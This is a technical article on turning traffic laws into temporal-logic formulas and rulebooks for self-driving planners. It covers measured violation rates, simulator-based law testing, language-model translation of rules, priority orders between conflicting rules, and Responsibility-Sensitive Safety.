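G((¬diverging-lane ∧ ¬acceleration-lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬town ∨ motorway)) ⇒ ¬pass-on-right)

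The inner brackets are there because the exception for towns does not cover urban motorways. Without them, under the usual order of operations, the ban would apply on any motorway, even in a traffic jam.

A program converted each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a trajectory snapshot by snapshot and signals when it breaks the rule. Esterle and colleagues then applied the automata to recordings of one merging area in Germany and one in China. About 1% of vehicles in the German recording and more than 2% in the Chinese one failed to merge in turn. Under German law, which was used for both recordings, drivers were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time in Germany and about 4% in China.

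An implication is true whenever its trigger is false, so any rule with a rare trigger will seem to be obeyed almost all the time unless the count is restricted to the moments when the rule applies. For example, roughly one in four lane changes left too small a gap to the car behind, but a lane change lasts only a moment, so these violations took up too little of the whole recording to notice.

Maierhofer and colleagues formalised nine rules for German interstates in metric temporal logic. They drew on Germany's road traffic regulations (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (the treaty behind many national codes), court decisions and advice from lawyers. They wrote each rule precisely in ordinary language before turning it into a formula, so that lawyers could check it. They then tested eight of the rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, following each for several seconds.

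| Rule | Vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 37.1% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 22.1% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 5.1% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 0.8% |
| Do not impede traffic by driving slowly | 0.2% |
| No stopping; no U-turns or reversing; form an emergency lane | 0% |
| At least one of the eight | 63.4% |

We can learn little about drivers from the zeros in the table, because nobody in the recordings stopped or turned around and no situation required an emergency lane. The zeros show only that the formulas produce no false alarms.

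The first figure is more surprising, because the formula assumes a machine's reaction time of 0.3 seconds. It also assumes braking of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the car in front. If both are travelling at 30 m/s, the required gap is only about 11 metres, compared with 32 metres for a driver who needs a full second to react. The gap grows quickly when the vehicle in front is slower. A car doing 40 m/s behind a lorry doing 25 m/s needs 62 metres, and drivers who close in on a lorry before overtaking may account for many of the violations. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), which measures other recorded traffic against formal rules, also finds that drivers often break the speed limit.

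Maierhofer and colleagues formalised five intersection rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. They used recordings from two German intersections without traffic lights, where nearly all drivers gave way correctly and about 90% satisfied the stop-sign rule. Most of the others rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line.

The 90% figure overstates how well drivers obeyed stop signs, because most vehicles in the recordings never passed one and satisfied the rule automatically. If fewer than half of the vehicles passed a stop sign and about 10% of all vehicles broke the rule, then more than a fifth of the drivers who passed one broke the rule as the formula defines it.

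The paper gives a violation rate of about 18% for traffic lights. This rate comes from simulated vehicles behaving at random, not from human drivers, and most of the violations were stops that came slightly too late.

### Using formal laws to search for violations

LawBreaker creates situations in which a self-driving car is likely to break the law, whereas recordings contain only situations that happened to arise. Sun and colleagues used it in a simulator on two versions of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu.

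They counted 60 rules in China's national traffic regulations that are relevant to a self-driving car. They could express 57 of these in their language, a form of signal temporal logic whose predicates describe the scene from the driver's point of view. Because a predicate such as "the traffic light ahead is red" doesn't refer to a particular light, the same formula works on any map. The other three rules were too vague to formalise, such as a duty to obey the instructions of ferry staff. They could test only 24 of the rules, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings.

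LawBreaker first works out the different ways of breaking a rule. For example, a car can break G((a ∨ b) ⇒ c) when a is true and c is false, or when b is true and c is false. The program then runs a batch of random scenarios and uses robustness to measure how close each came to each kind of violation. It keeps the closest scenarios, mixes and alters their details (the speeds of other cars, the weather, the time of day) and runs the new batch. Each search covered 420 scenarios.

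Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the scenarios ended in accidents. In some, it rushed a yellow light or drove fast in heavy rain. The newer version, which made its decisions with a deep learning model, drove more aggressively than the older, hand-programmed version and caused 96 of the accidents.

The search added less than these totals suggest. The 24 laws could be broken in 82 ways. In the scenario where guidance helped most, the search found an average of 25 of them per run, while random testing found about 20. In another scenario, the averages were 24.5 and 23.75. Most of the benefit came from having formal laws to test against. Earlier test systems mostly checked for collisions or near misses, so they would not have flagged a car that ran a red light without causing either.

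Some of the 14 violations are also not what a lawyer would call violations. Chinese law prohibits cars from passing a red light, but adds that those turning right *can* pass if they do not hinder anyone. LawBreaker's formula for this exception is roughly

G((red ∧ near-line ∧ turning-right ∧ nobody-with-priority) ⇒ F[0,2] moving)

which requires the car to move off within two time steps. A car that waits for the green light breaks the formula but not the law. Temporal logic has no operator for "may", so the natural way to write a permission is to remove a duty, as with the German green arrow. LawBreaker replaces the permission with a new duty, and does the same for green lights. This does help to expose cars that hesitate for no reason, which Sun and colleagues wanted to find, but it mixes timid driving with illegal driving. *ROMAN* (2026), a later test system, reuses the right-turn formula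 in the same form.

LawBreaker's basic red-light formula has the opposite fault. It requires the car's speed to fall below 0.5 km/h within three time steps but doesn't specify where the car must stop. A car that rolls over the line and stops just beyond it satisfies this formula but violates the German version, which forbids crossing the line, even though the two formalise almost the same rule.

### Can a language model write the formulas?

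Writing formulas by hand requires someone who understands both traffic law and logic. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) uses language models instead. The prompt lists the permitted operators and gives two worked examples, each of which splits a rule's text into parts, turns each part into a predicate, and joins the predicates in a formula. The model must then do the same for a new rule.

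The test set had 50 rules, taken mainly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention, with a formula for each. With two examples set aside, GPT-4 translated 35 of the other 48 rules correctly (72.9%) when the examples showed the reasoning step by step, and 21 (43.8%) when they showed only the finished formulas. A smaller model trained mainly on computer code got 50% and 12.5% right under the same two conditions.

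GPT-4's formulas were always grammatical. Its most common error was choosing the wrong connective, followed by choosing the wrong predicate. Connectives are easy to get wrong because legal English can use "and" where the formula needs "or". For example, a rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" needs "or", because a car is never at both at once. In the tests, only the GPT models correctly used "or" here.

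These scores come from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and are a poor guide to what is possible now, because models have improved so much since then. The preparation of the test set is a more lasting concern. Before giving the rules to the model, the researchers replaced vague phrases with concrete ones, so people did the hardest part of the work. For example, the StVO requires drivers to travel only at a speed at which they have constant control of the vehicle, and the researchers changed this to a speed below a maximum limit. That is a different rule, since a driver can lose control on ice well below the limit.

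Even a worked example in the prompt has a formula that is weaker than its rule. The rule requires a driver to signal for t seconds before overtaking, and the formula is G(overtake ⇒ P[0,t] signal). Under the paper's definition of P, the signal only has to have been on at some moment in those t seconds, so a single flash would satisfy the formula. A person checking a model's output can easily miss an error like this because the formula looks right.

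Researchers have since tried other approaches. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) divides the work into four stages and produces Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, instead of temporal logic. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses automata to guide a translator for general specifications, not just traffic rules. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives driving requirements for particular scenarios from traffic laws. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), language models draft formulas that describe dangerous test scenarios. An error in these formulas is less serious than an error in translating a law, because it only wastes a test.

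### What the formulas take for granted

A formula is only as reliable as its predicates, and most of the tests above had almost perfect information. Drones recorded the German interstate and intersection data, with the whole road in view from above. LawBreaker gave Apollo the true positions of other road users because Apollo's perception software was still under development. TR2MTL assumes that the sensors detect objects correctly. In real traffic, a van can hide a cyclist, and according to the survey by Manas and colleagues, slight changes to an image can make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

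Robustness offers some protection against small errors. Taking minimums and maximums never magnifies an error, so if every measured value in a formula is accurate to within 2 metres, the robustness is too. If a car is then measured as keeping a safe distance with 5 metres to spare, it has certainly kept a safe distance. A predicate such as "this is a stop sign" has no such margin because it is either right or wrong.

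Some predicates also concern the future. The interstate rule on merging forbids the ego vehicle from moving into the right-hand lane if a car on the slip road ahead is about to join that lane. A checker can use the rest of a recording to determine whether the car joined, but if it runs inside the ego vehicle, it has to rely on a prediction.

Writing a rule in logic also requires numerical thresholds. German law leaves "dense" traffic undefined, as the previous section described, so Esterle and colleagues set it at eight vehicles within 20 metres. In the interstate rules of Maierhofer and colleagues, a driver impedes traffic only by travelling at least 15 m/s (34 mph) slower than possible, which helps to explain why almost nobody broke that rule. At intersections, the ego vehicle counts as making another driver brake if that driver is within 15 metres behind it and slowing by at least 1 m/s².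 The ego vehicle is therefore held responsible even when the other driver brakes for a pedestrian, but not when it forces someone 20 metres back to brake hard. Such choices can change the results a great deal. Esterle and colleagues found far more violations of the safe distance than an earlier study had, and attribute the difference to including the driver's reaction time.

An exact formula can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. German drivers must stop at a yellow light if they can do so without braking too hard. Maierhofer and colleagues express this condition as "stopping in time has been possible *since* the light turned yellow", with 4 m/s² as the hardest braking allowed. By the usual definition of "since", the condition holds only while stopping is still possible. At 30 mph, a car needs about 22 metres to stop at that rate. If the driver carries on, the car soon gets closer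 to the line than that, the condition becomes false, and the car can cross without violating the formula. The condition should instead test whether the car could have stopped in time when the light turned yellow.

Exceptions and combinations make the formulas longer, which makes such mistakes more likely. At a junction, each of two cars may turn left, turn right or go straight, which gives up to nine combinations. The paper on intersections leaves some of these out of its printed formulas to save space. Its rules also don't cover police officers, pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams or junctions where the view is blocked. Covering each of these would add more exceptions.

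Software may be able to find some of the clashes. In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) represent two British junction rules as timed automata, which have a clock and move between states such as "at the junction" and "on the junction". They propose to run the automata for many rules side by side and use a program to check for clashes, such as the one between a red light and a green arrow. They also point out that without a further rule for a broken traffic light or a sign covered in graffiti, a car might wait forever.

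The other way to keep formulas short is to put the complicated conditions inside the predicates. China's law on junctions without traffic lights has several priority rules, for traffic from the right, turning vehicles and oncoming vehicles. Sun and colleagues write them as a one-line formula, which requires the ego vehicle to wait until no vehicle with priority is ahead. A single predicate, "a vehicle with priority is ahead", covers all these rules. Someone still has to write the code that computes this predicate, and a lawyer who reads only the formula won't see that code.

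## How does a planner choose when it cannot obey every rule?

Even with a perfect formula for every traffic rule, sometimes no trajectory satisfies them all. If a car pulls out and the ego vehicle has no room to stop, the planner may have to choose between hitting the car and driving onto an empty pavement. A checker would report a violation either way, so the planner also needs a way to compare how serious the violations are and how much each rule matters.

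### Rules with scores and ranks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a format called a rulebook, which consists of a set of rules and a priority order. The researchers used it on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a subsidiary of the car-parts maker Aptiv.

Each rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a violation score, r(x) ≥ 0. An outcome includes the motion of everyone in the scene, and a score of zero means that the ego vehicle has obeyed the rule. A program can compute this score from the robustness ρ of a formula as max(0, −ρ), which is zero whenever a trajectory satisfies the rule, no matter by how much, and otherwise measures how badly the trajectory breaks it.

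The choice of scoring function matters most when a violation is unavoidable. If every car above a 45 km/h limit scored 1, a planner that had to speed could not improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still brakes. They never exclude an outcome altogether, because every option may be bad and the car must still take one.

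The priority order is a pre-order, which means that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if rule a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a ranks at least as high as c. One rule may outrank another, the two may have equal rank, or they may be incomparable, meaning that the order does not rank them relative to each other.

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less:

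x ≲ y if, for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is an r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

### Ranking three ways past the van

Suppose the delivery van is blocking the lane in a country whose law has no exception for passing stationary vehicles. The ego vehicle has three options, with these illustrative scores:

| Trajectory | Collision (impact speed, m/s) | Solid line (seconds over it) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
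| Wait until the van leaves | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Let the oncoming cars pass, then cross the line slowly | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Cross at once, into oncoming traffic | 8 | 4 | 2 |

If the collision rule outranks the other two rules, and those two are incomparable, then both of the other options are better than crossing at once. Crossing at once causes the least delay, but it is the only option that ends in a collision, and the collision rule outranks every rule on which that option does well.

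The rulebook does not determine whether the planner should wait or cross slowly. Both options score zero on the collision rule, but waiting violates the delay rule more, and crossing slowly violates the line rule more.

Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because an authority can fix the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car waits if an engineer ranks the line above delay, and crosses if the ranking is reversed. Ranking the two rules equally doesn't by itself decide what the car does, but the engineer can then merge them into a single rule, such as a × (seconds over the line) + (seconds of delay). Crossing slowly then scores 6a + 15 and waiting scores 90, so the car crosses if one second over the line counts for less than 12.5 seconds of delay.

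Censi and colleagues tested a similar choice with the planner of nuTonomy's research car, placing a stationary vehicle ahead. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle. When they reversed the ranking, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room.

### Strict priority or a weighted sum?

If the order ranks every pair of rules, the comparison is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. The planner compares scores on the top rule first and moves to the next rule only if they are equal. The common alternative multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats both methods as special cases of a rulebook, with a weighted sum corresponding to rules of equal rank.

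Under strict priority, if the top rule scores collision risk, the planner will nearly always choose to stay parked, however late the passengers are, because every trip carries some risk. Rules therefore need thresholds below which the score is zero. Many trajectories then tie on the top rules, and the planner uses the lower rules to choose among them. Someone still has to decide how much collision risk to treat as zero.

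Weighted sums avoid this problem and suit an optimiser, a program that searches for the trajectory with the lowest total cost. Engineers often try to get the benefits of strict priority by giving safety a huge weight. Suppose the cost is

10,000 × (safety violation)² + 1 × (comfort violation)²

Suppose one trajectory has a safety violation of 0.1 and no comfort violation, so its penalty is 10,000 × 0.1² = 100. Another has no safety violation but a comfort violation of 11, so its penalty is 11² = 121. The optimiser chooses the first because its penalty is lower, even though this gives up safety for comfort.

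Raising the safety weight to 100 million fixes this case, because the first trajectory's penalty is now a million. But a safety violation of 0.001 would then have a penalty of 100, and the optimiser would again choose it over a comfort violation of 11. With a safety weight of W, the optimiser chooses a safety violation over a comfort violation whenever the safety violation is smaller than the comfort violation divided by √W. A larger weight lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero.

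*Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1954 result by the economist Gérard Debreu that no function giving each outcome a single number can reproduce a lexicographic order over two continuous scores. If such a function existed, then for each safety score, the outcomes with comfort scores of 0 and 1 would get different numbers, with a gap between them, and the gaps for different safety scores could not overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more possible safety scores than fractions.

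A planner that picks from a short list of candidate trajectories can avoid the problem by comparing them one rule at a time, but this does not work for an optimiser that improves a trajectory by following the slope of a single cost function.

### Relaxing the least important rules first

In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) keep strict priority among rules by solving several problems in turn. They sort the rules into ranked classes, with equal priority for rules in the same class. The planner first looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest class and tries again, then the second-lowest class alone, then both together, and so on upwards. With N classes, it may have to try as many as 2^N combinations. The planner still tries to keep violations of the relaxed rules small.

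The planner enforces the other rules with control barrier functions, which constrain steering and acceleration to keep the car in states that satisfy each rule. The car's physical limits always apply.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on three scenarios with eight rules. They ranked clearance from pedestrians highest and minimum speed lowest, with lane keeping and comfort just above minimum speed. In the first scenario, the ego vehicle had to pass between a parked car and a moving one. The required gaps grow with speed, so the vehicle could not keep them while driving at the minimum speed. The planner relaxed the minimum-speed rule and passed slowly, with a violation score of 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1, and obeyed the other seven rules.

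The third scenario exposed a fault in the priority order. Somebody had just got out of a parked car. Lane keeping outranked minimum speed, so the order favored relaxing the minimum speed alone, which made the ego vehicle stop behind the parked car. Xiao and colleagues thought that this "might not be a desirable behavior", so they overrode their own order and relaxed lane keeping and comfort as well, and the ego vehicle went round the car.

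The longer version, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), adds a planner that senses only 20 metres ahead. This planner stopped behind the parked car even in the first scenario, and the researchers had to move that car slightly aside before the ego vehicle would pass. The planner had followed the rulebook correctly, but the only rule that favoured moving was the least important one. The researchers point out that with a "reach goal" rule, they would not have needed to move the parked car.

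The same method can grade a finished trajectory, failing it if the planner can find a better one. In the second scenario, a hand-drawn trajectory went slightly too close to a pedestrian. The planner found an alternative that broke only the lane-keeping and minimum-speed rules, so the original failed. The test also fails a trajectory that is only slightly worse than the best one, and Xiao and colleagues suggest adding a "provisional pass" for such cases.

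### Shrinking the weights gradually

Solving for one rule at a time can also make a planner short-sighted. While it optimises the top rule it ignores the others, so it may settle on stopping behind a traffic jam when changing lanes would be just as safe and much quicker. Penlington and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping all the rules in a weighted sum and shrinking the lower weights as the optimiser runs:

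F(x, k) = r₀(x) + w₁(k)·r₁(x) + w₂(k)·r₂(x) + …

Here r₀ is the most important rule and k counts the optimiser's steps. Every w shrinks towards zero, each faster than the one before it. For any two trajectories, F agrees with the lexicographic order once k is large enough. How large k must be depends on the pair, so no single k works for every pair.

The method's mathematical guarantee covers only the top rule, r₀. The search approaches trajectories where no small change would reduce the violation of r₀, though a large change still might. How well the search handles the lower rules depends on how fast the weights shrink. In a toy problem with two rules, the fastest-shrinking weights led to the lexicographic optimum from only 2.5% of starting points, while the slowest led to it from all of them.

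Penlington and colleagues then compared their method, Lexicographic Descent, with solving rule by rule on 150 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. The five rules, from highest to lowest priority, covered collisions, staying on the correct carriageway, speed limits, arriving on time and lane keeping. The two methods tied in 117 scenes. The researchers also built a scene in which a car cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. Changing lanes was the best response because arriving on time outranked lane keeping. In 15 variants of this scene, Lexicographic Descent changed lanes 14 times, while the rule-by-rule method always stayed behind the jam. Lexicographic Descent did better overall in 13 of the variants.

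Lexicographic Descent's 13 wins make it look better than it was. Averaged over the 15 variants, it violated each of the three most important rules more than the rule-by-rule method did. Its two losses probably explain most of this. In one it briefly broke the speed limit, and in the other the car cutting in forced it onto the shoulder. Both methods also had to plan from scratch at every step in this scene, whereas a planner normally starts from its previous plan.

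The weights also stayed far from strict priority. At step k, each rule counted (k + 1)^(1/8) times as much as the next, which came to only about 2.2 times after the 480 steps each plan took. By then, the collision rule counted about 22 times as much as lane keeping. The lane changes therefore seem to come mainly from considering all the rules at once.

### Four tiers at ten plans a second

Other engineers keep the weights fixed and accept some trading between rules. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, present W-SQP, a research prototype from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers:

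| Tier | Rule families | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions; road boundary | 100,000,000 |
| Regulatory | Speed limit; traffic lights; keeping to the route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | Hard braking; jerk; sideways acceleration | 100 |
| Efficiency | Gap to other vehicles | 1 |

Ten times a second, W-SQP plans the next three seconds of driving. At each moment of the plan, every tier has one "slack", the amount by which the planner may break that tier's rules, and the penalty is the tier's weight times the square of the slack. Only the limits on the car's own acceleration, steering and speed are absolute. Sharing one slack among a tier's rules keeps the problem small enough to solve quickly, but smaller violations then add no penalty beyond that of the worst one in their tier.

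Hajieghrary and colleagues say that the weights provide a "priority bias", not strict priority. The planner penalises the square of each violation's size, or slack, and the safety weight is 1,000 times the regulatory weight. A regulatory violation therefore gets the same penalty as a safety violation when it is √1,000, or about 32, times as large. For example, going 10 centimetres past the road-edge margin gets the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by 3.2 m/s (7 mph). The researchers considered penalising the slack itself, which would make the planner obey a tier's rules exactly whenever possible if the weight were large enough. They chose squares because the optimiser failed less often with them.

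The median plan took 28 milliseconds to compute on a workstation, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds. The researchers therefore limited the solver to 90 milliseconds of processor time, after which the car uses the best plan found so far. About 12% of plans hit the limit, and with the limit in place the slowest took 104 milliseconds.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested W-SQP in a simulator on 150 complex scenes from the Waymo dataset, with other cars that react to the ego vehicle. A separate program scored it on 25 rules and compared it with a replay of the human driver's recorded path in the same scene. Two of the rules measure how closely the car follows that recording. The replay always scores 100% on both, even if the human drove badly, while a car that chooses a different but equally lawful lane loses points. They therefore reported these two separately from the 16 rules on safety and traffic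 law. The remaining seven mostly concern smoothness.

| Compliance | W-SQP | Replayed human |
|---|---|---|
| 16 safety and legal rules, average | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| 2 rules on resemblance to the recording, average | 89.9% | 100% |
| *Some of the 16:* staying inside the road edge | 97.1% | 99.98% |
| Staying on the drivable surface | 97.9% | 100% |
| Speed limit | 97.3% | 99.5% |
| Time gap to other vehicles | 88.5% | 85.9% |
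| Sideways clearance | 56.9% | 55.0% |

Two simpler planners scored 91.8% and 91.5% on the 16 rules, so W-SQP came closest to the human driver. Separating the two kinds of rule was worthwhile because averaging all 25 would have made W-SQP look worse for taking a different route through the scene.

Despite the near tie on the 16 rules, W-SQP had some serious losses. It was over the edge of the road in almost 3% of time steps, while the human driver hardly ever was, but it made up for this in the average by keeping better gaps. The average allows this trade, which the tiers are supposed to prevent, because it gives every rule the same weight. The losses on road edges, drivable surfaces and speed limits all came from the half of the scenes in which W-SQP strayed furthest from the recording.

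The compliance figures also count time steps in which a rule did not apply, which inflates the scores for rarely triggered rules, as in the tests on German roads. The planner has no counterpart for 12 of the 25 rules, including those on stop signs, crosswalks and giving way, so W-SQP's 98.8% for stop signs is weak evidence that it can obey them. A replayed driver cannot react to the simulated cars, which may be why W-SQP kept better gaps.

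Giving the four tiers different weights helps. When the researchers gave all four the same weight, the shortfall on the 16 rules grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. When they set every weight to the highest value, it was 1.03 points, so the improvement comes from the differences between the weights, not their size.

### What would a learned planner have to reproduce?

All of these planners search for a trajectory while the car is driving, using scores and priorities that engineers wrote, and none of them is a learned model. A learned planner has only its trained parameters, so training would have to teach it to detect when two rules conflict and to break the less important one as little as possible.

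A neural network would also have to switch abruptly between actions. If an oncoming car is a few metres closer, the best choice can change from pulling out to waiting, and a compromise that leaves the ego vehicle halfway across the line is worse than either. Engineers would also want a record of which rule the planner broke and by how much. W-SQP logs this for every plan, but a trajectory from a neural network does not include it.

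*TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out that the training objectives of learned planners do not explicitly include traffic regulations, so the planners obey the rules only implicitly or because another program filters their output.

Training can include the rules. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a model trained with a reward that scores several Highway Code rules. When the researchers removed the hierarchy of road users, which gives the most responsibility to those who can do the most harm, from the reward, violations of the hierarchy rose from 0% to 6.1%. Removing Rule 126, on following distance, raised violations of that rule from 5.9% to 8.0%. Violation rates for the other rules hardly changed in either case. So one model can learn several rules from separate parts of a reward. But these tests remove one rule at a time, so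 they don't show which rule the model would break when rules conflict. If a reward adds up the scores, it has the same weakness as any other weighted sum.

### Who sets the order?

So far, the people who build the planner mostly decide which rules take priority. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, ranks three rules by hand, with the one that most directly prevents collisions first and the one that mainly affects traffic efficiency last.

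Few people would object to that order, but other orders are more contentious. Censi and colleagues made their planner respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. The ego vehicle was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop and could not avoid hitting one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to brake and a gentler impact. When avoiding collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault took priority over avoiding those that somebody else caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, which made the crash harder but not its fault. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set priorities about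 safety and liability, after public debate.

Any such debate would have to cover many rules. nuTonomy's own rulebooks had about 15, but Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, which makes 19,900 pairs of rules to compare. They propose sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which leaves only 66 pairs of groups.

One ranking of the rules is also unlikely to suit every situation. *ScenicRules* gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may drive against the flow of traffic because making progress matters more than keeping to the correct side of the road. In dense traffic, hesitation confuses other drivers, so making the car's intentions clear should rank higher. Ranking every pair of rules again for each situation would be very inefficient, so the benchmark sorts its rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules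 and passenger comfort.

Sometimes it is better to write a legal exception into a rule than to change the priority order, as the van shows. A car that ranks the solid line above delay will wait behind the van for as long as the van stays there, but reversing the order would make the car overtake a queue at a red light too. It is better to have the line rule score crossing as zero where the law allows it, and to keep the priority order for conflicts that the law leaves open.

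Engineers can also learn some of these settings from data. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) fits the parameters of its rules to human driving, and in simulation the learned rules led to better plans than expert-written rules did. Censi and colleagues also suggest learning details such as how much room to leave beside an obstacle, but they would keep the safety rules fixed at the top so that bad data cannot override them. Recordings of ordinary driving are a poor guide to those top priorities because they contain very few moments when a driver has to choose between two crashes.

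## What changes when the other drivers are human?

To compare the three ways past the delivery van, the planner had to predict whether an oncoming car would hit the ego vehicle. On a real road, that depends partly on what the other driver decides. Human drivers also break traffic rules, follow local customs that differ from the law, and rely on the law to predict what the ego vehicle will do.

### Giving way to an intention

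British drivers should give way to people waiting to cross, but a planner can only estimate whether somebody is waiting to cross. Suppose a person is standing at the kerb beside a zebra crossing, and either wants to cross or is looking for a taxi. Let p be the probability that they want to cross. An engineer sets a cost of 100 for driving past somebody who wants to cross and 5 for stopping needlessly. The expected costs are then

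- driving on: 100 × p
- stopping: 5 × (1 − p)

Stopping has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 5/105, or about 4.8%. If p is 20%, the expected loss is 20 for driving on and 4 for stopping, so the car should stop.

The planner can also slow down and watch. Suppose that in any given second, 80% of people who want to cross step towards the road, compared with 10% of people looking for a taxi. By Bayes' theorem, a step raises p from 20% to 67%. A second without a step lowers it to 5.3%, which is still just above the threshold, so the car keeps slowing. Another second without a step lowers it to 1.2%, and the car drives on.

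Even a planner with accurate probabilities will sometimes break the rule. If it correctly gives a hundred people a 3% chance each of wanting to cross, it will drive past all of them, including the three or so who want to cross. A lower threshold for stopping would help those three, but the car would also stop for more people who are looking for taxis. These mistakes are hard to find afterwards, because a pedestrian who sees that the car isn't stopping may step back, and in the recording they then look like someone who never tried to cross.

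The pedestrian's behaviour therefore depends on the car's, and the planner has to account for this. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (Shu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) treats the scene as a game in which every road user has their own objective. Its planner first excludes anyone whose predicted path does not meet the ego vehicle's. It then uses the traffic rules to give each remaining road user a number from −1 to 1 that sets their assumed assertiveness. A pedestrian or cyclist on or near the road gets 1, and a driver facing a red light gets −1. Where priority is less absolute, as at a yield sign, the numbers stay between −0.25 and 0.25. The planner then searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of trajectories in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

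In simulation, the researchers started the ego vehicle and a human-driven car from the same positions and speeds, and changed only which of them faced the yield sign. The ego vehicle yielded when it faced the sign and went first when the other car did. An earlier version without traffic rules gave way even when it had priority. The researchers also ran the new planner on a university shuttle bus, which stopped at a stop sign and then crossed a junction among cars and pedestrians. The planner isn't a learned model, but it shows how the law can help predict what other people will do.

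### When other people break the rules

The weakness of this approach is that some drivers don't yield at yield signs. China had about 235,100 road accidents a year between 2017 and 2020, and drivers breaking traffic law caused about 86.6% of them, according to figures that Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) cite in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*.

A planner that predicts only lawful driving will pull out in front of a driver who is about to run a red light. If it instead has to allow for any driver breaking any rule at any moment, it can hardly move. It could not pass a car waiting at a side road, because that car might pull out, or an oncoming car on a narrow road, because that car might swerve.

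Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, tries to define how much a planner may trust other people. It has five rules:

- do not hit the car in front
- do not cut in recklessly
- treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take
- be careful where the view is limited
- avoid a crash if possible without causing another

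Mobileye turned these rules into formulas. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap follows the earlier formula for following distance, except that the two speeds may differ and the car behind may still be accelerating while it reacts:

d = v_rear·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_rear + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_front²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the reaction time, a the acceleration during it, b_min the gentlest braking expected of the car behind and b_max the hardest expected of the car in front. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the gap is 60 metres when b_min is 6 m/s² and 103 metres when it is 4 m/s².

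At junctions, the ego vehicle may rely on its priority as long as the other car can still stop with reasonable braking. Suppose a car approaches a give-way line at 30 mph, and its driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car needs about 36 metres to stop. If it is 50 metres from the line, the ego vehicle may continue. If it is 30 metres away and has not slowed down, the ego vehicle must brake, even though it has priority.

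In the mathematical model behind RSS, no crashes would occur if every road user followed its rules. If only the ego vehicle follows them, it should never cause a crash, but other drivers can still hit it. This guarantee depends on the chosen parameter values. Expecting harder braking from the car in front makes the ego vehicle safer but slower, and other drivers may move into a gap of 103 metres on a busy motorway. RSS also covers only a small part of traffic law. It defines a duty of care towards other road users, which the law mostly leaves vague, but it doesn't specify when a planner may cross a solid line or turn right on red.

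### Law or local custom?

In the recordings of German traffic, speeding and tight lane changes were so common that other drivers probably expect them. A planner that merges only into gaps that are legally long enough may wait at the end of a slip road while human drivers push in ahead of it.

Google once thought its cars should sometimes follow custom. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, the lead software engineer of its self-driving project, told Reuters that the cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when surrounding traffic was speeding, because driving more slowly could be dangerous. Prakken's case for "rule-guided" cars supports the same view.

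In 2022 Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars in the United States to remove a feature that let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when no other road users seemed to be nearby. Many human drivers do the same, but the US road safety agency considered it a crash risk.

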